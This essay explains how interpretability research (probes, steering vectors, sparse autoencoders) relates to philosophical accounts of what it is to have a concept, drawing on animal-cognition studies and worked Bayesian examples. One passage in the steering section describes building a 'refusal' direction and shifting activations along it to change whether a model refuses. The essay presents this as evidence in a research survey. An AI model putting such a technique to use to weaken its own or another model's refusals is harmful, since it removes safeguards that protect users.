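# When a neural network can be said to have a concept

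## What researchers find inside networks, and what philosophers mean by a concept

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out those rules by examining the network's internals, and their papers often report that a language model "has", "represents" or "has learned" some concept.

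*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an imagined case involving a single neuron, one of the network's elementary computing units. The neuron has a large value whenever the current word is "blue" and a value near zero otherwise. When researchers raise or lower that value, the model writes more or less about blue things. Barez and colleagues conclude from this that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. That conclusion is close to the ordinary claim that the model has the concept of blue.

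To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured, what they changed, and what the word "concept" adds to a report of the measurements. Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the model has a concept, because they disagree about what concepts are.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it learns by predicting the next token. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a trained model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be".

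Between the text and the prediction comes a fixed series of steps. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector, which is the same for "bank" whether the sentence concerns rivers or loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them twice. An attention module adds, at every position, a weighted mix of information from other positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how information about "class" can reach the position of "it". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, then transforms each position separately and adds its result. If *h* stands for the vectors as they enter a layer, the layer computes

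*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

The vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends.

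Just as a vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a vector of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with several thousand axes. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each number. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the products. A single neuron is the special case in which one number has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

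Early work looked for meaning in single neurons and often found several unrelated meanings in one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Another reason to look beyond single neurons is that no operation in the residual stream treats the individual axes specially, so a meaningful direction need not line up with any of them. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that straight directions are enough as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including structures that spread over several interacting subspaces.

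### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner give the example of testing whether a model's activations carry information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A toy model with only two activation values at each position might produce these values after four sentence openings.

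| Opening | Activation | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| The keys | (3, 2) | 1 |
| The dogs | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The key | (2, 3) | −1 |
| The dog | (0, 1) | −1 |

Neither number alone separates the plural openings from the singular ones. The first is 3 or 1 for the plurals and 2 or 0 for the singulars, so any cut-off puts at least one opening on the wrong side, and the second does no better. Subtracting the second from the first separates all four. A linear probe learns this kind of rule. It computes a score *w*·*h* + *b*, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. Here *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0 work, with a positive score meaning "plural". For a new opening with the activation (4, 2.5), the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as plural. The logistic function converts that score into a probability of about 0.82.

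A probe's high accuracy on sentences outside the training set shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues warn. The probe may even have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

In steering, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They choose a vector *v* and a strength *α*, and replace *h* with *h* + *αv*. A common choice for *v* is the average activation of one group of inputs minus that of another. In the toy model the plurals average (2, 1) and the singulars (1, 2), so *v* = (1, −1), which here is also the probe's direction. With *α* = 1, steering changes the activation for "The key" from (2, 3) to (3, 2), which is the activation for "The keys". If the model then continues with "are" instead of "is", that is evidence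 that this direction affects the choice of verb. With *α* = 4, the activation would be (6, −1), which is far from anything in the table, so a change in the output would be weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Arditi and colleagues built a vector from the difference between prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Moving activations along this vector strongly changed the model's tendency to refuse. This is good evidence that the vector has a causal influence on refusal, but it doesn't fully explain refusal, because a steering vector can shift several things at once and other structures that matter for refusal may remain undiscovered.

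Researchers who train a probe or build a vector in this way already have a distinction in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a list of coefficients *z*, usually several times longer than *h*. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

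‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁,

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, with *λ* setting the weight of the penalty. The penalty drives most coefficients to zero for any given token.

The dictionary's entries have no labels. To label one, a researcher or an automated pipeline collects the passages on which its coefficient is highest, looks for what they have in common, and proposes a description such as "blue". This description is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by steering. Entries can split, and they can duplicate or absorb one another.

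### Concepts as parts of thoughts

Interpretability papers define "concept" in competing ways, and the word was in use long before they were written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, calls them recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Thinking that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, which philosophers write as BIRD and FLY. Someone who classes an unfamiliar creature under BIRD can apply what they already know about birds, such as that it may well fly, and someone who learns that birds have feathers can store that fact under the same concept.

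Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) begin by quoting the logician Gottlob Frege, who complained that the word's sense is sometimes psychological, sometimes logical and "sometimes perhaps a confused mixture of both". They name two dominant views, that concepts are mental representations and that they are abstract objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists the view that concepts are abilities.

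On the representation view, the default in cognitive science, a concept is an item in the thinker's mind or brain that combines with others much as words do in a sentence. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs have parts that stand for Dave, Cathy and being taller, those parts help explain how a physical process in her brain can also be good reasoning, and how a finite mind can have an unlimited number of different thoughts. Daniel Dennett objected that people ascribe thoughts where no such item exists. It can make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program has that content.

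The abilities view holds that the concept CAT is something a thinker can do, such as telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett supported it with a regress argument. If an inner word or image explains why someone understands "cat", something must also explain why that word or image means cat, and appealing to another inner item raises the same question again. Defenders of representations answer that the abilities also need explaining, and that inner representations and the processes operating on them explain them best.

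On the third view, concepts are senses, abstract objects that serve as the meanings of words. A sense presents a thing in a particular way. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man but differ in sense, so someone can learn something from hearing that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke defended this view by arguing that there are concepts no human will ever acquire, and that these can't be representations in anyone's mind because nobody has them. Margolis and Laurence reply that they could be types of representation without instances, like a word that no one has yet uttered. Critics also ask how a mind can be related to an object that has no causes or effects, since "grasping" a sense is only a metaphor for that relation.

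These views assign different roles to the neuron for blue. For a representation theorist, its activation could be the concept. An ability theorist would look at what the model can do with blue things in conversation, and would treat the neuron as part of the explanation of how it does so. A sense theorist would deny that any neuron could be a concept, though it might be part of the physical state through which the model grasps one. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues against settling the dispute by splitting the term into concepts₁, concepts₂ and concepts₃, partly because the parties disagree about how to study minds at all, and partly because doing the same elsewhere would make almost any real dispute look verbal. The views can also be combined, for instance if concepts are mental representations that philosophers sort by the senses they express.

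Having a concept also differs from having a word. "Bank" is one word for two concepts, and people seem able to form a new concept first and find a label for it later. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have concepts, because believing something requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and that understanding arises only among creatures who interpret each other's speech. Many philosophers are unconvinced and point to birds that hide food. Some species must recover more than 10,000 caches in a season, and in experiments on one species, the birds fetched perishable items first. Birds that had stolen from others also moved their own stores if another bird had watched them. Robert Brandom and others would still not credit such animals with concepts because, in their view, the animals do not use their representations in the right kind of reasoning.

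The distinction is easy to overlook in language models, because their inputs and outputs are both tokens. But a token may be only part of a word. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may split "photoperiodism" into several tokens, so a researcher who finds a trace of "photo" in the activations cannot tell which concept it belongs to.

### Vehicle, content and the two senses of "feature"

Treating activations as representations requires distinguishing the vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that carries a representation, from the content, which is what the representation is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the toy model, the vehicle would be the activation's position along (1, −1), and its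 content, if it has one, would be that the subject is plural. Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", as Millière and Buckner observe, while philosophers reserve the word for items with a more specific explanatory role, so a pattern that researchers call a representation may not have content.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the distinction to separate two lines of research. Research on contents is about whether a language model represents facts about things in the world or only patterns in the distribution of words. Research on vehicles is about when models use single neurons and when they use directions that run across many. Answering one question can leave the other open. The vehicle is clear for the neuron for blue, but its content could be the colour or the word "blue" together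 with the words that tend to surround it, and the evidence in the story fits both.

Researchers use their favourite term, "feature", both for things inside a network and for properties of its input. Olah and colleagues wrote in an influential 2020 paper that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. But they also described neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", and the heads are in the picture. One of the three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines features as properties of the input for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. But its example is curve detectors, which are in the network rather than the image.

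Later works divide along the same line. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. The token "dog", for example, may have the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, though they note that older machine-learning research also used the word for attributes of the input data. Barez and colleagues treat a feature as a geometric structure in activation space.

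Even the internal sense covers several kinds of thing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits (the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour), and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also finds no consensus definition. It adds that some features, such as "reach arm", concern what the network is about to do, so anyone who looked for matching properties of the input would misdescribe them.

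To avoid the confusion, we can use "feature" only for the internal item, a direction or unit that researchers treat as one element of representation, and "content" for what that item represents. Someone who says that an image classifier has a dog feature is then making two claims, that the feature exists and that it represents dogs, and one can be wrong without the other. For example, researchers may have found a real and stable direction that represents fluffy-looking things rather than dogs.

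## A label for a capacity, or a claim that could be false

Someone who says that an image classifier has a dog feature may also say that it has the concept DOG. Suppose the classifier correctly sorts 98 out of 100 photographs of dogs and cats. That is a capacity, something a system can reliably do, and people can agree that the classifier has it without knowing how the classifier works. Saying that the classifier has the concept DOG may just be a way to label this capacity, or it may be a further claim that could be false.

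### Two uses of the word

On the cover-term use, "the classifier has the concept DOG" means that the classifier contains whatever internal structures support its capacity to sort dogs from cats. Nothing sorts photographs without some mechanism, so the capacity guarantees the concept. If *C* stands for the capacity and *A* for the attribution of the concept, the probability of *A* given *C* is

P(*A* | *C*) = 1.

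No further evidence can lower a probability of 1. The attribution would still hold if researchers discovered that the classifier relies on the grass behind the dogs, or that it uses one neuron or ten thousand.

An attribution of this kind can't explain the capacity either. If we replace "concept" with its definition, "the classifier can tell dogs from cats because it has the concept DOG" becomes "the classifier can tell dogs from cats because it contains whatever lets it tell dogs from cats", which is true but already known to anyone who knew about the capacity.

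A substantive attribution adds something testable to the capacity. There must be some possible evidence *E* for which

P(*E* | *C* and *A*) > P(*E* | *C* and not *A*).

The capacity appears on both sides of the inequality. Testing the classifier on a thousand more photographs of the same kind would give researchers more evidence about whether it has the capacity, but wouldn't help them decide between two accounts that both include the capacity. The inequality also means that the absence of *E* would count against the attribution, because if *E* is more likely when *A* is true, its absence is less likely. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. The inequality is a graded form of falsifiability, since a claim can satisfy it even if no single result would refute the claim.

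### A worked example

Suppose a system recognises dogs in photographs, sketches and written descriptions. Hypothesis *A* is that one shared structure produces all three abilities. The rival hypothesis is that separate mechanisms handle the three kinds of input and together produce the same performance. To test *A*, researchers teach the system something new about dogs using only photographs, then check whether it applies the new information to sketches and descriptions. *E* denotes a pass on this transfer test.

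Suppose that, before the test, the two hypotheses are equally likely. A system with a shared structure would pass with probability 0.9. A patchwork would pass with probability 0.3, perhaps because its mechanisms overlap a little. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. After a pass, Bayes's theorem gives

P(*A* | *C* and *E*) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

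After a failure, the probability of a shared structure is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. A failure changes the estimate more than a pass does because a failure is seven times as likely from a patchwork as from a shared structure, while a pass is only three times as likely from a shared structure as from a patchwork.

A second, independent test with the same probabilities would raise the estimate from 0.75 to 0.9. Repeating the first test with slightly different sketches would hardly change it, because a patchwork that had passed once would probably pass again. If a patchwork were as likely as a shared structure to pass, a pass would leave the estimate at 0.5.

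The weak point is the figure of 0.3, because it depends on an estimate of how often a patchwork would pass, and a critic may say that a good patchwork would pass much more often. Researchers can investigate that disagreement, for instance by building patchworks and testing them. If "concept" is used as a cover term for the capacity, the patchwork has the concept too, so there is nothing to investigate.

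### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in a 1981 paper, "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints its next line. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same possibility in 1956, as an objection to using conversation as a test of intelligence.

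Within its length limit, the machine can discuss dogs as sensibly as the people who filled its table. On the cover-term use, it therefore has the concept DOG and every other concept its conversations require. Yet its stored lines about dogs are no more connected to each other than to its lines about income tax. Block used the machine to argue that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

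No conversation within the limit could be evidence for a shared structure over the table, because the table gives the same answers as a system with a shared structure would. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the effects of changing the machine. If engineers changed one entry so that the machine replied to one particular opening by saying that dogs lay eggs, all its other conversations about dogs would stay the same, whereas a comparable change to a shared structure would affect many of them.

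Nobody could build the full table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of 100 tokens, and even the small fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. For a real network the serious rival is a patchwork of partial methods, which will break down somewhere, and this is why a transfer test can be informative. (Gareth Evans raised a similar choice with an imagined language of only a hundred sentences, which a speaker might know one by one or through their parts.)

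### The precedent in animal research

Animal behaviour researchers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported that pigeons could learn to peck at a key according to whether a photograph showed a tree. The pigeons correctly sorted photographs of distant trees and parts of trees, as well as near misses such as a stick of celery or a vine on a wall. Other researchers cited the result as proof that pigeons have concepts.

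Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, argued that sorting Xs from other things doesn't by itself show that an animal has a concept of X. A person can learn to pick out distributors, a part of some car engines, by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. Allen and Hauser would say that this person recognises distributors but does not recognise them *as* distributors. Recognising an X only takes some way of sorting Xs from other things, which may rely on a property that happens to coincide with being an X. Recognising something as an X takes a representation that is separate from the perceptual cues. Someone who knows what distributors do can accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a useless object with the right shape. Success at sorting ordinary engine parts doesn't guarantee either ability.

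Allen and Hauser's clearest case is the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. E. O. Wilson reported that the workers treat almost any inoffensive object as a corpse if it is daubed with oleic acid, a product of decay. They even carry off living nestmates daubed with it. In an ordinary nest, dead ants, and only dead ants, smell of oleic acid, so Allen and Hauser accept that the workers recognise dead ants. They deny that the workers recognise them as dead, because only the smell guides the behaviour. People use many signs of death and can change how much they trust each one. For example, since the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they no longer treat the lack of a pulse as conclusive.

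Allen and Hauser then proposed an experiment on wild vervet monkeys in East Africa. A vervet mother recognises her own infant's distress call. If an infant had recently died, researchers could play a recording of its call from a hidden speaker. The mother might look towards the speaker as she did when the infant was alive, become agitated and perhaps search, or carry on with what she was doing. Allen and Hauser thought a lack of response would be the most informative result. A mother who believed her infant was missing would do best to search, and young vervets rarely spend more than an hour or two away from the group, so if she did not respond after several days, this would suggest that she took the loss to be final. They also suggested comparing a mother who had seen a leopard take her infant with a female who had not seen it.

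Allen and Hauser presented this as a thought experiment, without results, and acknowledged its problems. A silent mother may not have heard the call, or may have taken it for another infant's. She may also have stopped responding because the call no longer led to anything, although they assumed, partly on unpublished data, that the change would come too quickly for this to be the explanation. The obvious control, taking living infants away from their mothers, was ethically unacceptable.

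If the mother responded as usual, this would count against the concept, if only slightly, though they say it would not support the concept but need not count against it either. The probabilities of the three responses must add up to 1. If a mother who has the concept is more likely to be silent than one who lacks it, and no less likely to be agitated, she must be less likely to respond as usual.

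Povinelli and Henley (2020) made a harsher criticism of such tests after studying whether animals that had learned to hook and pull a tool could transfer the operation to ropes. They concluded that reasoning about perceptible relations would explain any results they could have obtained, and that every existing protocol for detecting higher-order reasoning in animals has the same flaw. If so, no result shows that higher-order reasoning is *necessary* to explain the behaviour. But a hypothesis can explain a result without having made it likely, which is why a pass in the worked example counted against the patchwork even though the patchwork could explain it. To answer this criticism, researchers would have to say in advance how often reasoning about perceptible relations alone should succeed.

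### Five things researchers have meant by "concept"

Definitions of "concept" differ in how much they leave open to this kind of test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from a library of human-understandable tags for documents. In *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a concept is a hidden variable, such as tense or sentiment, that helped generate a text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) uses categories fixed by rules but does not offer this as a definition of concepts. Writing about psychology, the philosopher Edouard Machery describes the concept of a thing as a body of information about it, stored in long-term memory and used by default in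 most higher cognition (*Précis of Doing without Concepts*, 2010).

| A concept is | What holds almost automatically | What could turn out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A tag for a human-understandable topic | A model built around the library has a place for every tag | That place responds to the right texts and has the expected effect on the output |
| A hidden variable behind the text | The concept belongs to the assumed process that generated the text | A particular component of the activations tracks that variable |
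| A set of data points | Some unit is active on the whole set | Some unit is active on the set and on nothing else |
| A rule for membership | Some rule fits the system's answers | The system computes this rule and not another that agrees on the cases tried |
| Information used by default | Nothing | The same information comes to mind across many tasks and contexts |

When concepts are treated as sets of data points, what counts as learning a concept determines whether the claim that a network has learned it could be false. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of learning, including detection and separation. Detection requires a unit (one or more neurons of a sparse autoencoder) that is active on every example of the concept. A unit that is active on all inputs detects every concept, so a claim based on detection can hardly be false. Separation also requires the unit to be inactive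 on everything else in the observed data. Suppose that an activation is a single number, that examples of the concept lie at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and that something else lies at 5. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each neuron is active on one side of a cut-off, and a unit is active where all its neurons are. Any unit that is active at both 2 and 8 is therefore also active at 5, so no unit can separate the concept.

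The third grade, approximation, extends the requirement to possible inputs outside the observed data. In an ordinary ants' nest, a detector for oleic acid perfectly separates dead ants from everything else. It would mistake a living ant daubed with the acid for a dead one, but an ordinary nest contains no such ants. A unit that passes the separation test may therefore do no more than recognise an X in Allen and Hauser's weaker sense.

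The definition of Liu and colleagues places the concept outside the model. They assume that hidden variables *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on generate both a context *x* and the token that follows it. Under certain conditions, they prove, a model trained to predict the next token will have activations *f*(*x*) that are approximately a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of the variables:

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** [log P(*z*₁ | *x*), log P(*z*₂ | *x*), …] + *b*,

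where **A** is a matrix of weights and *b* is a constant vector. One of the conditions is that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the variables, which is doubtful for an opening like "She saw the bat". If the conditions hold, the formula has a place for every concept before anyone examines a particular model. What remains open is whether a component that the method recovers really tracks, say, tense. Liu and colleagues test this with pairs of texts in which one concept differs.

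Machery's definition leaves the most open, and psychologists have disputed the part of it that could be false. Lawrence Barsalou found that people judge how typical something is of its category differently in different contexts, and concluded that long-term memory contains no fixed concepts. Smith and Samuelson suggested giving up concepts altogether. Machery replied with other findings of Barsalou's, including that people confirm that skunks stink as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that has stunk up the neighbourhood. They are slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on if the sentence hasn't already suggested it. So some information seems to come to mind whatever the context, while other information depends on the context. Typicality judgements also correlate at about 0.8 when the same person repeats them, compared with about 0.5 between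 different people. All parties agreed that people can classify skunks but disagreed about how memory supports that capacity, and reaction times could be evidence about that.

### Is the cover-term use harmless?

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need a theory of concepts. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, around their library of more than 33,000 concepts, which they made by merging hundreds of millions of free-form tags extracted from millions of documents. They trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text, and they inserted a module between the main body of the model and its output that gives each concept its own direction. An engineer can trace an output to the concepts that contributed to it, retrieve similar training data, and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Madsen and colleagues report average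 benchmark scores within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

For this purpose, "concept" is a convenient name for a set of controls. If Madsen and colleagues had written "labelled direction" throughout, their measurements would be the same, and they would still have made claims that could be false, such as the claim that predictions depend on these directions. The word "concept" can mislead readers into conclusions they wouldn't have drawn from "labelled direction". For example, they might assume that a model with "the concept of medical advice" will recognise medical advice in an untested language or format.

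Labels can also simply be wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons of an earlier model, GPT-2. The descriptions closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

A philosopher who thinks that concepts are abilities has a different objection, which is that a capacity should guarantee the concept and that this guarantee is not a defect. The answer depends on which capacity the philosopher means. If having DOG requires drawing inferences about dogs as well as sorting them, then crediting a classifier with DOG adds a substantial, testable claim to the claim that it sorts photographs. It adds nothing if the classifier has already been credited with both abilities. Whether an attribution is substantive always depends on the capacities already granted, so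 a paper has to state those capacities before a reader can tell what "concept" adds.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea is inclined to treat "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in many ways, rather than pick one correct definition. He was answering Sarah Fisher, who had pointed out that language models lack several features of human conceptual thought. A demanding definition could require all the resources that his own theory assigns to human thinkers, such as working memory and control over attention. A less demanding one could require only representations that combine for general purposes, and would then cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But a system that met only this definition might lack the powers of inference that the other resources explain. Shea therefore recommends saying which attributes one means by "concept"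 and what they explain.

This advice replaces one vague question with several that researchers can answer with evidence. One researcher can say that a model has concepts in the narrow sense, and another that it lacks them in the demanding sense, without contradicting each other, and each can look for evidence of the attributes they mean. The advice would also reveal when someone is using "concept" only as a cover term for a capacity, because they could name no attribute beyond the capacity itself.

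Shea's own starting point is harder to apply to machines. He began by pointing to instances, the representations that people recombine when they deliberate, so that he could be wrong about the properties of concepts and still be talking about concepts. If those representations turned out not to combine freely, we would have learned something surprising about concepts. Nobody can begin that way with a language model, because people dispute whether it contains any instances.

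### Machery's case against the word

Shea allows that a natural kind might one day settle which definition is best. Machery defines a natural kind as a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of a common causal mechanism. Water is an example. Samples of water behave alike because they consist of the same molecules. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Machery argued that concepts are not a natural kind.

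Machery's reason is that a person typically has at least three separate bodies of information about dogs. A prototype records which properties are typical of dogs. A set of exemplars records particular dogs, such as Fido and Rover. A theory records causal and functional knowledge, such as why dogs behave as they do. He holds that people use all three by default, often in different mental processes, and that the three have little in common beyond the features that define a concept.

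The evidence comes from three decades of experiments on how people classify things and generalise about them. Prototypes best explain some results, exemplars explain others, and theories explain still others. For instance, when Proffitt and colleagues asked tree experts to judge generalisations about trees, the experts often relied on ideas about causal mechanisms rather than on how typical a tree was. Machery's hypothesis also predicts that people will take longer to answer when two of the bodies of information support different answers.

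Machery concluded that psychologists should stop using "concept" as a theoretical term. A passage in *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'* gives his practical reason. If psychologists said instead that classification involves prototypes, exemplars and theories, it would be clear that they had to describe each of these and explain how the processes that use them fit together.

Critics have accepted much of the evidence but rejected Machery's conclusion. According to *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), a review in *Analysis*, he multiplies concepts instead of eliminating them, since prototypes, exemplars and theories all meet his definition of a concept. *Theoretical Indispensability of Concepts* (2020) defends the word by arguing that concepts are a functional kind, which scientists identify by its role rather than its composition. Such a kind is worth keeping if models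 that include it explain and unify more than models without it. The essay adds that visual perception may have its own prototypes, so calling a representation a "prototype" doesn't establish whether it is inside the visual system or is one that a person thinks with.

Machery also thinks that philosophers and psychologists mean different things by "concept". Philosophers want to know what allows people to have beliefs and desires about dogs at all, while psychologists want to explain how people classify dogs and generalise about them. Metapsychology's review of *Doing without Concepts* objects that he leaves out the philosophers who treat concepts as abilities, and assumes too quickly that the two fields can't be compared.

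If Machery is right about the evidence, attributing a concept to someone predicts less than people expect. The attribution can still be substantive under his own definition of a concept as information that a person uses by default across many tasks, as the dispute over reaction times shows. For example, an observer might see a hairless, three-legged dog that looks just like one she used to know. The dog is a poor match for a prototype but a good match for an exemplar, her memory of the earlier dog. If she relies on a theory instead, she may disregard its appearance because its parents were dogs. Knowing only that she has the concept DOG, we can't tell which judgement to expect. Claims about neural networks have the same gap when they don't specify what kind of information a feature carries.

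### How far an attribution reaches

Even when an attribution is well supported, people can still disagree about what else the system can do. Keller and Eisenmann discuss this for the word "understanding", drawing on Chen and colleagues' distinction between ability-based accounts, which require only satisfactory behaviour, and model-based accounts, which require satisfactory internal representations. A machine can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

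Keller and Eisenmann mainly dispute two arguments for dismissing cognition in language models outright. The first is that a model trained only to predict the next token must process text in a simple way. They reply that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are just as simple and have still produced complicated behaviour. The second argument treats cognition as all or nothing, so that one kind of failure proves its absence. For example, Tomer Ullman modified a standard puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, now an old model, could still answer as though the person were fooled. Ullman concluded that language models probably had no theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors came from failing to infer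 that a person can see inside a transparent bag, and that stating this explicitly removed many of them.

In the transfer test, a system with the attributed structure failed only one time in ten, so a failure lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.125. If an unrelated difficulty makes even a system with the structure fail half the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 0.42. Keller and Eisenmann are right that failures like these don't settle the matter. But they claim only that it is too early to rule out understanding, and they give no positive reason to credit a model with it.

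Wu is concerned with the opposite mistake of reading too much into a success. Consider two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Each can determine whether any two places connect and which route is shortest, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports on a new layout, covering all fifteen possible connections between the six places, but only one system builds a new map, while the other keeps the old one. No question about the first layout, however difficult, would have revealed this difference, because the two systems agree on every answer. Both work their answers out, unlike Block's machine, but a perfect score in using a map is equally likely from either system, so it does not show whether a system can make one.

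Wu gives a similar example with categories. Both systems classify devices by the rule "has a trigger and a charge". The new rule is "has a trigger or a gate, and has a charge". A system might adopt the new rule perfectly when someone states it, yet be unable to work it out from labelled examples, even when the examples rule out every other candidate. Wu collects such gaps in a table, simplified below.

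| What researchers have established | What they can credit | What needs more support |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks a target across different presentations | Recognition across those presentations | Learning new targets from fresh evidence |
| It applies a rule or map in a way known to be correct | Classification and inference throughout that domain, including untried cases | Discovering the rule or map |
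| It repeatedly learns rules from full descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning the same rules from examples |
| It repeatedly learns rules from sufficient examples | Learning from examples, for that family of rules | Choosing which examples to examine |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | Retention under those conditions | Longer or wider retention |

If researchers know that a system searches an accurate map outwards from the starting place, one step at a time, they can prove that it will find the shortest route between any two places, without testing every pair. A substantive attribution can thus explain the successes that researchers have seen and predict others that they haven't, which a cover-term attribution cannot do.

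Wu applies the table to Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on records of Othello games. They found information about the state of the board in the model's activations, and when they altered that information, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that ordinary play could not produce. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took this as evidence that language models build models of the world. Wu accepts the claim as a description of how the network represents the board and uses that representation. The evidence doesn't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, or remember them afterwards.

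These paired systems are artificial, and they prove only that one ability doesn't logically guarantee another. Skill at using maps may still be good evidence of skill at making them, if most systems that have the first also have the second. Wu grants this, but points out that the support then comes from background knowledge about such systems and not from the test of map use alone. The table also doesn't depend on any theory of what concepts are. Whichever theory they prefer, researchers who report that a model "learned the concept" still have to say whether someone supplied the rule, whether the model inferred it from examples, and whether the model kept it.

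## When two representations count as the same concept

Saying that a model "learned the concept" of a dog presupposes that there is one concept to learn, and usually that it is the concept people have. Both assumptions require a rule for counting concepts. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, separates what it takes to have a concept from individuation, or what makes something the concept APPLE rather than ORANGE. Philosophers individuate concepts in at least four ways: by what the concepts apply to, by what a thinker could learn from equating them, by the inferences they support, and by the mental items that carry them.

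### What a concept applies to

A concept's extension is the collection of things it applies to. If concepts are counted by extension, two concepts with the same extension are one concept. Frege, who used the word "concept" differently from most later philosophers, took a concept to be a function that gives "true" for some objects and "false" for others. As Margolis and Laurence point out, functions that give the same value for every object are the same function.

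This way of counting concepts is attractive because it requires no knowledge of anyone's mind. An observer can compare how two people with different beliefs about dogs, or a person and a machine, sort the same photographs.

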